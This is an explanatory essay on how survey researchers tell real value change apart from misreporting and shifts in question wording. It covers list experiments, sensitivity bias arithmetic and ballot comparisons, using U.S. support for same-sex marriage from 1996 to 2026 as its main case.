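# Whether survey-measured value shifts reflect changed values or changed expression

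## How survey answers can change when values do not

Opinion surveys are the main evidence on how a population's values change over time. Pollsters put the same question to a fresh sample of people every year or so, and when a larger share gives a particular answer, readers usually infer that a larger share holds that view. This inference can be wrong, because answers can change while values stay the same if people conceal their views from interviewers or the words of a question take on a different meaning. Political scientists, sociologists, psychologists and economists have built methods for distinguishing these possibilities, but most are weaker than one would like.

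Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% of U.S. adults in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 65% in May 2026. Americans may have changed their values between 1996 and 2022. They may instead have changed what they were willing to say, if supporters who kept quiet in 1996 spoke up later or opponents in 2022 gave pollsters an answer they did not believe. The question may also have changed, either because someone altered the wording or because the same wording now brings something different to mind. Each explanation may account for part of the 44-point rise, and the practical task is to estimate how much.

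### The vocabulary

A *latent attitude* is what a person values or believes, whereas their answer to a survey question is an *expression*, something said or done in a particular setting and before a particular audience. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. People can do this at a dinner table or a political rally as well as in an interview. *Social desirability bias* is the error in survey estimates that arises when respondents want to look good to others.

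Which views people hide depends on what they believe others think, and those beliefs are often wrong. *Pluralistic ignorance* is widespread error about what most other people privately think. The social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the concept about a hundred years ago, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). A person who wrongly supposes that nearly all the neighbours oppose same-sex marriage may keep quiet about supporting it, which makes the neighbours more likely to make the same mistake. In *Misperceptions About Others*, Yang and Bursztyn (2022) pooled 434 measured perceptions from field studies with more than a million observations. They found that such errors were widespread, and much larger when people judged a group they did not belong to. Where the errors are large, learning what others really think could quickly change people's public answers without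 changing their private views.

*Measurement invariance* means that a question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way across groups or years. If it holds, a person with a given attitude would give the same answer in 1996 as in 2022. Psychologists check for it when they compare groups, because without it a gap in average scores may reflect only a difference in how people read the questions. *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire*, for example, examines a mental-health questionnaire for children.

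*Cohort replacement* is a change in a population average that occurs as younger generations replace older ones, without any individual changing. Suppose 20% of a departing generation supports a policy, 70% of the generation replacing it does, and the replacement affects 30% of the adult population. National support then rises by 15 points although nobody has changed their mind. Cohort replacement counts as a real change in the population's values, but it has different causes from persuasion and appears differently in the data.

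### When the question changes

In *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (2005), Tom W. Smith, a survey researcher at the University of Chicago, gives two rules for handling changes in survey questions. The first is "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." The second is to change the measure when the same wording no longer keeps the same meaning. In 1954, for example, Gallup asked Americans which city had the "gayest" night life, meaning the liveliest. In the late 1940s, people took a question about "another war" within ten years to mean something like the Second World War, but after fighting broke out in Korea, pollsters had to write "world war" to keep that meaning. Smith cautions that such shifts are uncommon and seldom fast when a question uses standard words. Attributing a change in answers to a change in a question's meaning therefore requires specific evidence in each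 case.

In 1988 the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, began asking whether homosexual couples "should have the right to marry". From 2006 to 2018 the word "should" was missing, apparently by accident, so respondents judged the statement that such couples "have the right to marry". After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, an opponent could agree with that statement as a fact about the law. Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, recalculated the trend. Support grew by 1.88 percentage points a year up to 2018 with the two wordings mixed together, and by 1.67 points a year up to 2022 with the original wording alone. The missing word therefore slightly inflated the rate of change, but the corrected series still rises from 11.8% in 1988 to 67.5% in 2022. Measured support fell from 67.6% in 2018 to 64.4% in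 2021, when "should" came back, but the effect of the wording is hard to isolate because the pandemic had also moved the survey from in-home interviews to the web and telephone.

### The arithmetic of a false trend

The possibility that people misreport their views has attracted more formal work. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, start from an identity. Write T for the share of people who truly hold a view, M for the share who report it when an interviewer asks directly, and B for the difference that the sensitivity of the question makes:

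M = T + B

B is the *sensitivity bias*. It is positive when people overreport the view and negative when they underreport it. Social desirability bias is one part of B. Another part comes from people who misreport their views mainly to avoid prison rather than to look good.

Usually nobody knows T, but voting is an exception because officials count ballots. In the 1952 American National Election Study, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Not all of that 11-point gap is sensitivity bias, because some respondents misremembered and people who agree to an interview may vote more than people who refuse.

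To study a trend, write the identity once for each year and subtract:

M₂ − M₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (B₂ − B₁)

If the bias is the same in both years, the last bracket is zero and the measured change equals the true change, however large the bias is. Blair and colleagues make this point about comparisons between groups of respondents in one survey, and it also applies to comparisons between years. A false trend requires a *change* in bias, so showing that people lie to pollsters about a subject is not enough to discredit a trend on it.

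Suppose, as an invented example, that the bias on the marriage question was minus 5 points in 1996, because some supporters hid their view, and plus 5 points in 2022, because some opponents pretended to be supporters. True support would then have risen from 32% to 66%. That is 34 points rather than the measured 44, so a little under a quarter of the measured rise would come from the change in bias. If the bias had been minus 5 in both years, true support would have risen from 32% to 76%, the same 44 points as measured. For the whole measured rise to be false, the bias would have to shift by 44 points, for example from minus 22 to plus 22.

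The size of the bias depends both on how often people misreport and on how many people have something to misreport, as follows from a footnote in the article by Blair and colleagues. If one opponent in five always claims to be a supporter, and supporters always answer truthfully, then when true support is 20%, the false claims add 16 points and the survey shows 36%. When true support reaches 70%, there are fewer opponents, so the false claims add only 6 points and the survey shows 76%. The survey therefore measures a rise of 40 points when the true rise is 50. In general, if a fraction *a* of opponents claim support and a fraction *b* of supporters deny it, the measured change is the true change multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). Constant rates of misreporting therefore make a trend look smaller than it is. Misreporting can exaggerate a trend only if those rates change, as they do in the invented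 marriage figures, where about one supporter in six hides their support in 1996 and about one opponent in seven pretends to be a supporter in 2022.

### What makes people misreport

Whether such habits change is partly a question about respondents' surroundings. Blair and colleagues propose what they call a social reference theory, which holds that sensitivity biases a person's answer if and only if four conditions are all present:

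1. The respondent has a *social referent* in mind, a person or body who might judge or punish the answer. It may be the interviewer, a spouse in the next room, the government, or the respondent's own conscience.
2. The respondent believes that the referent can learn the answer, or at least make a fair guess at it.
3. The respondent believes that the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers silence.
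4. The respondent expects a cost for failing to comply. The cost may be embarrassment, a fine, prison or violence, and it may fall on other people.

If any one of these conditions is absent, a direct question may work well. In the marriage example, a supporter in 1996 might have expected an interviewer to disapprove of a yes, and an opponent in 2022 might have expected disapproval of a no. Both would be answering about the same thing and risking the same kind of disapproval. Only the answer they presume the interviewer prefers has changed, so the bias would shift from understating support to overstating it.

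When answers change but values do not, the cause is mostly what respondents believe about the survey, and those beliefs need not be accurate. Afrobarometer, a survey project covering several dozen African countries, ends its interviews by asking who the respondent thinks sent the interviewer. Blair, Coppock and Moor show in their supplementary materials that the answers vary widely between individuals and between countries, and that many people name the government. Someone who thinks the government is asking has a reason to be cautious that a neighbour answering the same question may not have. People also differ in whom they want to please. Some circles encourage people to hide racist views and others to flaunt them, so one sample can contain opposite biases that partly cancel out.

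The theory also implies that a change in survey method can create a false trend. A polling firm that replaces its interviewers with a web form removes one of the most obvious referents. If respondents had been adjusting their answers to suit the interviewer, the bias changes in the year of the switch, and the published series shows a shift in opinion that never happened.

### How a list experiment works

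Estimating the bias requires a second measurement that respondents have less reason to distort. The most popular method in political science is the *list experiment*, in which respondents say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced it in a 1984 dissertation.

In a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, researchers divided respondents into groups at random. The control group heard four harmless statements about the campaign, such as having seen posters in the area or having met a politician, and each person reported only how many were true. A second group heard the same four and a fifth, that the respondent had voted for a party or politician because of a gift of money. The control group reported 1.73 true statements on average and the second group 1.96. Because the groups were random, the four shared statements should contribute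 equally to both averages. The difference, 0.235 before rounding, therefore gives an estimate that the fifth statement was true for 23.5% of respondents. When interviewers asked directly, 7.6% admitted it, so the direct question understated the share by an estimated 16 points. A third group heard a different fifth statement, which mentioned receiving money but not being swayed by it. For that statement, the list estimate was 20.4% and the direct question produced 23.0%, a difference well within sampling error. Kenyans seem to have been willing to admit that a politician had paid them but reluctant to admit that the payment influenced their vote.

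Besides random assignment, the calculation requires that adding the sensitive item not change how people count the harmless ones ("no design effects"). This fails if, for example, respondents report a low number overall to distance themselves from the sensitive item. Respondents must also count the sensitive item truthfully ("no liars"). They may lie when all the items apply to them or none do, because a truthful count would then reveal their answer to the sensitive item. Designers therefore include one harmless item that nearly everyone will affirm and one that nearly everyone will reject. Even with these items, the method cannot correct the answers of people who do not admit the truth to themselves.

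Lépine, Treibich and D'Exelle (2020), in *Nothing but the truth*, had respondents conceal their answers by holding marbles behind their backs and moving one from the right hand to the left for each statement they agreed with. Respondents then reported only the total. Each person answered two lists, only one of which included the sensitive item, and so served in both the control and treatment groups. Estimated misreporting of condom use was 17 percentage points among 500 sex workers in Senegal, and estimated misreporting of violence by a partner was 16 to 20 points among 1,700 women in Burkina Faso. The two lists gave consistent results, and using both cut the standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, by about 40%. This consistency is reassuring about the harmless items, but it would not reveal a respondent who concealed the same fact both times.

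Noise is the great weakness of the method. Blair and colleagues compare the two techniques for a survey of 2,000 people in which half truly hold the view and the direct question is off by 10 points. The variance of the list estimate is

[T(1 − T) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

where N is the number of respondents, V the variance of the count of harmless items and C the covariance between that count and the sensitive trait. With typical values from past studies, V = 0.75 and C = 0.025, the terms in the bracket come to 0.25 + 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.35. For the direct question the corresponding figure is 0.24. The list estimate is therefore about 14 times as variable, with a standard error of 4.1 points against 1.1, and it would take 28,000 respondents to match the precision that a direct question achieves with 2,000. Nearly all of the excess comes from the harmless items, which is to say from the very thing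 that protects the respondent.

So a biased direct question can easily give a more accurate estimate than an unbiased list experiment. With 1,000 respondents, the list experiment has the smaller expected error only if the direct question's bias exceeds about 5.6 points; with 2,000, the threshold is 3.9 points. The bias must be even larger, above 16 points, for a survey of 1,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

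A change in bias over time is even harder to estimate, because it is the difference between two noisy differences. Suppose pollsters had run a list experiment and a direct question side by side on 1,000 people in 1996 and again in 2022. With the same typical figures, the standard error of the estimated change in bias would be roughly 8.5 points. The 10-point shift in the invented marriage example would be barely distinguishable from no shift, but a false trend of 30 or 40 points would stand out clearly.

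### How large the biases usually are

Pooling many studies reduces this noise. Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment run through the end of 2017, published or not, and found 487 in 154 papers. They kept the 264 for which they could obtain a direct-question estimate and the original researchers had expected misreporting in a definite direction. For each, they subtracted the list estimate from the direct estimate. They then fitted a random-effects model, which allows the true bias to differ between studies and estimates its average and spread.

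The average bias was minus 3.5 points in the 196 experiments where researchers had expected underreporting, and plus 12 points in the 68 where they had expected overreporting. Blair and colleagues summarise the biases as typically smaller than 10 points and in some domains close to zero, which describes the underreporting experiments well but the overreporting experiments less well. Bias also varied greatly by topic. Support for authoritarian governments was substantially overreported, while questions about prejudice showed almost no bias, which surprised the researchers.

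Some of the figures in circulation are slightly wrong. *Errata*, a note on the 2020 article, lists eleven corrections to the article's text, all to figures that its table of results gives correctly. The text wrongly gave the average for underreporting as minus 3 and the threshold at 1,000 respondents as 5.5 points, and it gave one estimate about attitudes to gay people the wrong sign. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.

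It is debatable how much the average biases support the reliability of survey trends. If the bias on some question went from minus 10 to plus 10, it would create 20 points of false trend, which is less than half of the rise in support for same-sex marriage. But the bias on an individual topic can be far from the average. The model's 95% range for the true bias in a new study runs from minus 26 to plus 19 points where researchers expect underreporting, and from minus 13 to plus 36 where they expect overreporting. Many of the experiments were also so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth, which was the case for 98 of the 264. Blair and colleagues prefer the cautious reading that average biases of 10 or 15 points can be ruled out in most areas, but smaller ones cannot. The analysis also sorts biases by topic, not by decade, so it shows roughly how big they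 tend to be but very little about how fast they can change.

### Whether there is one attitude to measure

Everything so far depends on the assumption that each person has a single true attitude, which their answer either matches or does not. Blair and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It fails if people have no definite view on the matter or have several.

There are good reasons to think that changes in survey answers often don't reflect changes in values. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people are conflicted over most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds at the time. The theory was meant to explain why the same people give different answers when asked again and why trivial changes in a questionnaire shift the results. On this account, a trend can arise because the news has made some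 considerations easier to call to mind than others. Respondents would still be answering sincerely, and their values may not have changed.

*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025), a draft paper in political science, treats a survey answer as a social act. In one of its examples, a citizen eager to vote speeds on the way to the polls, has an accident, and never gets to vote. If that person tells a pollster "I voted", the answer is false, but it may convey their sense of civic duty better than the truth would. The paper makes a similar argument about norms. People uphold a norm partly because they expect others to uphold it, and they form that expectation from what others say. A public answer is therefore part of the norm, and researchers who discard the social component of answers as error lose some of what they wanted to know.

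These objections apply more to the idea of a "true" figure than to the arithmetic. T can instead stand for the share of people who would give the answer in private, with nothing to gain or lose by it, and B for the difference an audience makes. Both quantities exist even when people are ambivalent, and a change in B still produces a trend in public answers that does not appear in private ones. However, these definitions do not justify calling the private answer the real one.

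### What each explanation predicts

Because list experiments are so noisy, researchers also look at secret behaviour such as voting, at repeated interviews with the same people, and at what happens when social pressure suddenly lifts. No single method settles the matter. List experiments cannot detect a change in how people understand a question, because they use the same words as the direct question and any shift in meaning affects both. Repeated interviews can separate cohort replacement from individual change, but it is hard to distinguish people who have become more candid from those who have been persuaded.

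| Evidence | Changed values | Changed willingness to say | Changed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Move about as much as public answers | Move less than public answers, or not at all | Move with public answers if the wording is the same |
| Secret behaviour | Moves in the same direction | Stays roughly where it was | Stays roughly where it was |
| Repeated interviews of the same people | People change and stay changed; under cohort replacement they stay put while the average moves | People change their answers as the social climate changes | People change their answers to the affected item but not to related items |
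| Social pressure lifts | Answers hold | Answers move towards private views | Answers hold until someone rewords the question |

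## Support for same-sex marriage in the United States, 1996 to 2022

Gallup first asked Americans about same-sex marriage in March 1996, three years after Hawaii's Supreme Court put the subject on the national agenda by ruling that refusing marriage licences to same-sex couples was sex discrimination. Gallup asked whether the law should recognise "marriages between homosexuals" as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages (Stollwerk 2017, *Essays on the Measurement of Public Opinion*). In 1996, 27% said it should. Support rose 44 points to 71% in 2022, an average of about 1.7 points a year.

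The series became the standard example of fast value change partly because other survey measures rose with it. Stollwerk plots nearly 100 national polls from 1994 to 2014, which show support rising steadily to an average of just over 56% in 2014. The share of Americans who told Gallup that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022. By then, 55% of Republicans favoured legal same-sex marriage. But over the same years, politicians and celebrities also came to support same-sex marriage, and people began telling its opponents that they were on the wrong side of history, so some opponents may have stopped telling pollsters what they thought.

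Changes in wording are easier to deal with. Gallup later replaced "homosexuals" with "same-sex couples", and such small differences can matter. In nine telephone surveys of North Carolina voters between 2013 and 2016, Husser and Fernandez asked a random half about "gay marriage" and the other half about "same-sex marriage" (*Gay Marriage Tends to be More Popular than Same-Sex Marriage*, 2016). Support was 47.0% for "gay marriage" and 42.1% for "same-sex marriage", a bigger gap than the change in opinion over those three years. One experiment they cite found that the word "homosexual" lowered support, but a meta-analysis of 138 surveys found no systematic difference. In any case, the General Social Survey kept "homosexual" throughout, and its corrected series rose at almost the same pace as Gallup's.

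### A list experiment on marriage

In 2013, Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk tested whether people were misreporting their views by putting a list experiment in a nationally representative online survey (*Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?*). Respondents said how many policies on a list they supported, but not which ones. A control group of 899 people saw four policies: President Obama's health care reform, making birth control illegal, cutting spending on food stamps, and laws against drunk driving. A second group of 979 saw the same four and "Allowing gays and lesbians to marry legally". Nearly everybody favours drunk-driving laws, hardly anybody wants to ban birth control, and people who like Obama's reform tend to dislike cutting food stamps, so most totals for these four would fall near two. In the control group, 53% answered two,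 and only about 8% answered zero or four, which would reveal their view of every policy.

After weighting, the averages were 1.83 and 2.42, which implies that 58.6% supported same-sex marriage. When the same people answered a direct question later in the survey, 56.3% said they did. If opponents had been pretending to support it, the list estimate should have been lower than the direct one, but it was about 2 points higher. The 95% interval for the list estimate runs from 46.7% to 70.4%, however, so the direct question could have overstated support by almost 10 points or understated it by 14.

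Lax and colleagues also checked whether seeing marriage on the list had influenced the direct answers. Those answers differed by only 1.3 points between respondents who had seen it and those who had not. They describe this as a powerful test, but with about 900 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 points or more.

The list estimates put support for same-sex marriage at 15% among people who said directly that they opposed it and 93% among those who said they supported it. Taken at face value, this means about 6% of the whole sample were hidden supporters and 4% were hidden opponents, so the two errors nearly cancelled out in the overall estimate. Lax and colleagues give the example of a religious conservative who privately favours same-sex marriage but belongs to a church that condemns it. They also allow that the pattern may be noise, since counting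 list items is harder than answering a direct question and neither format offered a "don't know" option to people without a clear view.

They found no statistically significant misreporting in any group when they broke the results down by party, region, religion and education. College graduates came closest, showing about 10 points more support on the list than when asked directly. Well-educated Republicans accounted for most of that gap. In 2011, the same researchers had run a list experiment on a law against job discrimination, reasoning that a more widely accepted norm might exert more pressure. It also showed no overall bias.

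Both surveys were online and had no interviewer, so they are weak tests of what people say to one. Telephone polls in 2013 found average support of 53%, slightly below the online figure. If people had been overstating their support to interviewers, the telephone figure would probably have been higher, although the samples were not strictly comparable.

### Marriage and the workplace

*The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2013) provides evidence that people hide anti-gay views. In November 2012, the researchers recruited 2,516 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half answered eight questions on sexuality directly, anonymously and on their own computers. The rest gave veiled answers through a version of the list technique. Among those asked directly, 16% said they would not be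 happy to have an openly lesbian, gay or bisexual manager, compared with a veiled estimate of 27%. The share who did not think hiring discrimination should be illegal was 14% in direct answers and 25% in veiled ones.

The difference was much smaller for marriage. On a question nearly identical to Gallup's, opposition to legal recognition was 18.8% when people answered directly and 23.0% under the veiled method, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among Democrats, however, opposition doubled from 10% to 20%. Among Republicans it rose from 48% to 54%, which could also easily be due to chance, but the share unhappy with a gay manager rose from 35% to 67%. Coffman and colleagues take this to mean that support for same-sex marriage was a norm mainly among Democrats, while nearly everyone had learned that hostility to gay colleagues was unacceptable.

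The participants did not represent the country. Their median age was 26, only 16% were Republicans and 43% had no religion. An opponent of same-sex marriage might feel out of place in such a young and liberal group, so the Democratic result may not apply to the same extent elsewhere.

A larger study in Chile found the same kind of concealment about the workplace. *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments* (Listo, Muñoz and Sansone, 2025) surveyed 4,000 people online in late 2024, three years after Chile legalised same-sex marriage. As in the study by Lépine and colleagues, each person received two lists on each topic. Asked directly, 80.7% said they would be comfortable supervising a gay employee, but the list estimate was 57.3%. The gap was 15 points for working closely with a gay colleague and 22 points for having a gay supermarket cashier. People still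 guessed that others were less comfortable with gay employees and colleagues than the list estimates indicated, a pattern known as pluralistic ignorance. Respondents could also pledge part of a possible lottery prize of about $100 to an LGBTQ charity, and those who pledged nothing were less comfortable by the list estimates and misreported more.

The table shows how much direct questions overstated acceptance in these studies and in an Argentine study on marriage. A minus sign means they understated it.

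| Survey | View | Asked directly | By list | Acceptance overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | Supports same-sex marriage | 56.3% | 58.6% | −2.3 points |
| Argentina, 2015 | Supports same-sex marriage | 53% | 53% | 0 points |
| Mechanical Turk, 2012 | Opposes recognition of same-sex marriage | 18.8% | 23.0% | 4.2 points |
| United States, 2011 | Supports a law against job discrimination | 67.1% | 69.5% | −2.4 points |
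| Mechanical Turk, 2012 | Does not think hiring discrimination should be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% | 10.3 points |
| Mechanical Turk, 2012 | Not happy with a gay manager | 16.2% | 27.0% | 10.8 points |
| Chile, 2024 | Comfortable with a gay colleague | 82.0% | 66.9% | 15.1 points |
| Chile, 2024 | Comfortable with a gay cashier | 87.4% | 65.7% | 21.7 points |
| Chile, 2024 | Comfortable supervising a gay employee | 80.7% | 57.3% | 23.4 points |

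The marriage estimates are close to zero, and the large gaps all concern work. A plausible reason is that opposition to same-sex marriage was still a respectable political position in 2012 and 2013. Only 13 states issued licences to same-sex couples in October 2013, and prominent politicians defended the bans in the others. Opponents could present their position as a view about law or religion, but someone who says they would dislike having a gay boss is admitting a personal prejudice, which fewer people would approve of.

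The two American results on job discrimination fit this explanation less well, since one shows a 10-point bias and the other shows none. But the 2011 list estimate has an interval of 51.9% to 87.1%, so a bias of that size could have gone undetected. The samples and the wording also differed.

The wording of the questions is another reason for caution about the large gaps. In Chile the statement on the list was an accepting one, such as "I would feel comfortable supervising a gay employee," and the Mechanical Turk questions about managers and hiring were worded the same way. If people tend to lose count or round down when a list gets longer, the method will register hidden discomfort where there is none. On Mechanical Turk, agreement was lower under the veiled method on all five opinion items, including whether gay people can change their orientation, where agreement is not a sign of tolerance.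 Miscounting cannot explain all the results, because the veiled method also raised the share who reported a same-sex experience, from 17% to 27%. In Chile, formal checks found no sign that the longer list distorted answers, but the estimated bias about supervising a gay employee ranged from 15 to 35 points depending on which harmless statements accompanied the statement and which statistical controls Listo and colleagues used.

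Blair, Coppock and Moor pooled the list experiments on attitudes to gay people conducted up to 2017 and found a very small average bias. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives the corrected figures. Where researchers had expected overreporting, direct answers were 1.8 points lower than the list estimates, the opposite of the prediction. Where they had expected underreporting, direct answers were 1.0 point lower. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The Chilean study came later, and its result is well outside these averages.

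### When groups misreport in opposite directions

The Argentine study examined what a zero difference between list and direct estimates might conceal. In *Two-Sided Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, Díaz, Díez and Dion used a nationally representative survey of 1,200 people from June 2015, five years after Argentina legalised same-sex marriage. The list and the direct question both put support at 53%. But after adjustment for other characteristics, support among men was 63% by the direct question and 44% by the list. Among women it was 49% and 62%. Among evangelical Christians it was 26% and 68%, and among everyone else 62% and 51%.

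There are good reasons to doubt these figures, which imply that Argentine men exaggerated their support, women hid theirs, and the two errors cancelled out. Díaz and colleagues had predicted the opposite for men and women, because they expected norms of masculinity to make men reluctant to admit support. The sample included only 176 Evangelicals, and the 95% interval for their support runs from 28% to 108%, although support cannot exceed 100%. Only the gaps for men and for Evangelicals were distinguishable from zero.

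Neither this study nor the American one establishes that misreporting cancels out, though both show how it could. If the two kinds of misreporting cancel out at one moment, the national total is still correct. But they may grow or fade at different rates, which would distort the measured trend.

### Polls and secret ballots

Between 1998 and 2012, voters in more than 30 states decided ballot measures on same-sex marriage, voting in private with no one to please. Powell (2013), in *Social Desirability Bias in Polling on Same-Sex Marriage Ballot Measures*, found that opposition to same-sex marriage was 5 to 7 points higher on election day than in the preceding polls. Powell concluded that some opponents had misled the pollsters. Dolan (2013), in *Same-sex marriage polling faces a Bradley effect*, reports that Powell found no significant discrepancy for measures on taxes, bonds and term limits.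 Hopkins (2011) had similarly found that polling errors were most predictable on measures about socially sensitive groups or topics.

In *Findings from a Decade of Polling on Ballot Measures*, Egan (2010) had already examined 167 polls on 32 measures and reached a different conclusion. The polls accurately predicted the vote against marriage bans but underestimated the vote for them by about 7 points. Much of this gap came from undecided voters, who appear in polls but not in election results. When Egan divided them in the same proportions as decided voters, the polls understated support for the bans by only about 3 points.

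An opponent of same-sex marriage can hide by claiming to be undecided, so this adjustment may remove some of the concealment Powell was looking for. Egan's other tests are stronger evidence against concealment. If people were afraid of seeming intolerant, the error should have been larger in states with more openly gay residents and should have grown as the country became more tolerant. It was no larger in those states, and it shrank over time. In six elections Egan also compared polls by live interviewers with automated polls, in which people answer a recorded voice by pressing keys. The automated polls missed by 1.4 points on average and the live ones by 0.9, which is no real difference.

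Powell found more bias in states with larger Republican and highly religious populations, according to the University of Maine's *UMaine Researcher*. This is odd if tolerant surroundings pressure people to hide their opposition, though such states also have more opponents who might misreport. Lax and colleagues object that poll respondents may differ from the people who turn out to vote, and that ballot measures often have confusing wording. If religious conservatives turned out in unusual numbers to vote on marriage, polls could be wrong about marriage measures but not bond measures even if every respondent answered truthfully. Powell's 5 to 7 points are therefore better read as an upper estimate of concealment among voters.

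Ballots can also show whether private behaviour changed along with the polls. In 2006 Virginians voted to add a ban on same-sex marriage to their state constitution. In November 2026 they voted to remove it, as McFall (2026) reports in *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote*. The ban had been unenforceable for more than a decade and the electorate had partly changed, so the two votes do not measure the size of the shift. But if people had changed only what they told pollsters, the result of a secret ballot would not have reversed.

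### How much of the 44 points could be expression

Bias can create a false trend only if it changes over time, and nobody measured it in 1996. Lax and colleagues knew of only two earlier list experiments on gay rights, the older of them from 2006. Any figure for the bias in 2022 is also a guess, based on evidence about ten years older. Powell expected the problem to fade as opponents became too few to distort the totals.

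Suppose first that people answered honestly in 1996. If the direct question overstated support in 2022 by the 4 points that Coffman and colleagues found, the true rise was 40 points. If it overstated support by 10 points, about the most that the 2013 list experiment allows, the true rise was 34 points.

In 1996, however, opposition may have been the safe answer. Someone who spoke up for same-sex marriage might have worried about being taken for gay, and even in 2012 many people hid that they were not heterosexual. On Mechanical Turk, 11% said so when asked directly, against 19% when the survey method concealed individual answers. If surveys missed 10 points of real support in 1996 and counted 10 points of false support in 2022, true support rose from 37% to 61%, and changed expression accounts for 20 points of the 44-point rise. That would require about one in four supporters to have hidden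 their view in 1996 and about one in four opponents to have pretended to support same-sex marriage in 2022.

The earliest ballot results are evidence against much hidden support for same-sex marriage. If many supporters had been afraid to tell pollsters their views, same-sex marriage should have done better in the secret vote than in the polls. In Hawaii in 1998, a poll three weeks before the vote found 25% in favour of letting the legislature ban same-sex marriage, and the measure passed with 71%. That poll was an extreme case, but Egan found that polls generally underestimated support for such bans, and by more in the earlier years. If polls already overstated support for same-sex marriage in the late 1990s, the true rise could have been larger than 44 points.

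Steady misreporting in both directions would also make the measured rise smaller than the true one. The 2013 figures imply that roughly a tenth of opponents claimed to be supporters and a little over a tenth of supporters claimed to be opponents. If those rates were accurate and had held since 1996, the true rise would have been about 55 points. On the available evidence, changed expression probably explains less than 10 points of the measured rise, and an estimate much above 20 would be hard to defend.

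### Changed minds and new generations

Most of the rise therefore needs another explanation, and cohort replacement can supply only part of it. People who turned 18 after the 1996 poll made up roughly 45% of American adults in 2022. Even if all of them had supported same-sex marriage, and support among the older 55% had stayed at 27%, national support would have reached only 60%. The surviving older adults were probably somewhat more favourable in 1996 than those who have since died, which raises the figure a little. But even on the unrealistic assumption that all the younger adults were supporters, nearly half of the older ones would also have had to be supporters for the national figure to reach 71%, so many people must have changed their answers.

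Published estimates are consistent with this. Husser and Fernandez cite Baunach's analysis of the years 1988 to 2006, which attributed much of the change to people changing their minds rather than to cohort replacement or other changes in the population's makeup. They also cite a 2006 survey in which just over half of Californians said their opinion on same-sex marriage had changed over time, though people do not remember their past opinions very reliably.

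However, Emerson and Essenburg, whom Lax and colleagues cite, followed nearly 1,300 Americans from 2006 to 2012 and found little evidence that their opinions had changed. Such a study misses cohort replacement because it leaves out people who come of age after it begins. But over six years, new adults make up only about a tenth of the population, too few to produce the roughly 10-point rise in support expected at its usual pace. Either the participants' opinions were unusually stable, or some of the rise in the polls during those years was a change in what people told pollsters.

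## The fall in acceptance of gay people since 2020

Support for same-sex marriage has fallen six points since 2022, to 65%, mostly because fewer Republicans support it. In May 2026, Gallup found that 37% of Republicans favoured legal recognition, down from 55% in 2022, while support among Democrats was 87% in both years. Support among independents fell from 73% to 67% over the same period, but it was 76% in Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025), so the drop is recent and may be noise. The share of Republicans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell further, from 56% to 35%.

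The fall among Republicans is too large to be chance. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone, according to FOX 13 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). If about 300 of them were Republicans, an 18-point fall is more than four times its standard error. Some of the fall may come from supporters of same-sex marriage no longer calling themselves Republicans, but that would not change the national figure.

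Either many Republicans changed their minds about same-sex marriage, or the norm against opposing it weakened and they now say what they thought all along. If only the norm changed, true support among Republicans was already about 37% in 2022, and nearly three in ten Republican opponents told Gallup they supported same-sex marriage. Their false answers would have added 18 points to measured support, three times the gap that Coffman and colleagues found among Republicans in 2012. The norm may have grown stronger in the following decade, so this is not impossible. But a weaker norm does not always lead people to admit to more prejudice. *Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) reports that after the 2016 election, prejudice towards groups Donald Trump had targeted in his campaign became more acceptable, yet both Trump and Clinton voters reported less prejudice of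 their own.

### The Implicit Association Test

Psychologists have tried to reduce the reliance on candour with *implicit measures*, which use reaction times to test people's associations. People find their responses on these tests harder to control than a stated answer. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. In the version about sexuality, people aren't asked for an opinion. They use two keys to sort words and pictures that appear one at a time on a screen. In one stage, "gay" shares a key with "bad" and "straight" with "good", and in another the pairings are swapped. Someone who associates gay people with bad things should sort faster when "gay" and "bad" share a key.

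The score, called D, is the difference in average speed divided by the spread of the person's response times:

D = (mean time when "gay" and "good" share a key − mean time when "gay" and "bad" share a key) / standard deviation of the response times

Suppose someone averages 800 milliseconds with the first pairing and 700 with the second, with a standard deviation of 320. D is then 100/320, or 0.31, which indicates a preference for straight people. The scoring drops any response slower than 10 seconds. It also excludes anyone who answers more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, because they are pressing keys without looking.

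Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) report in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* that when people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.50 on average. A single score is therefore too noisy to classify an individual, but averages over thousands of people can still be precise. They also recommend using "implicit" to mean only that the test measures something indirectly, because a fast response may not be unconscious.

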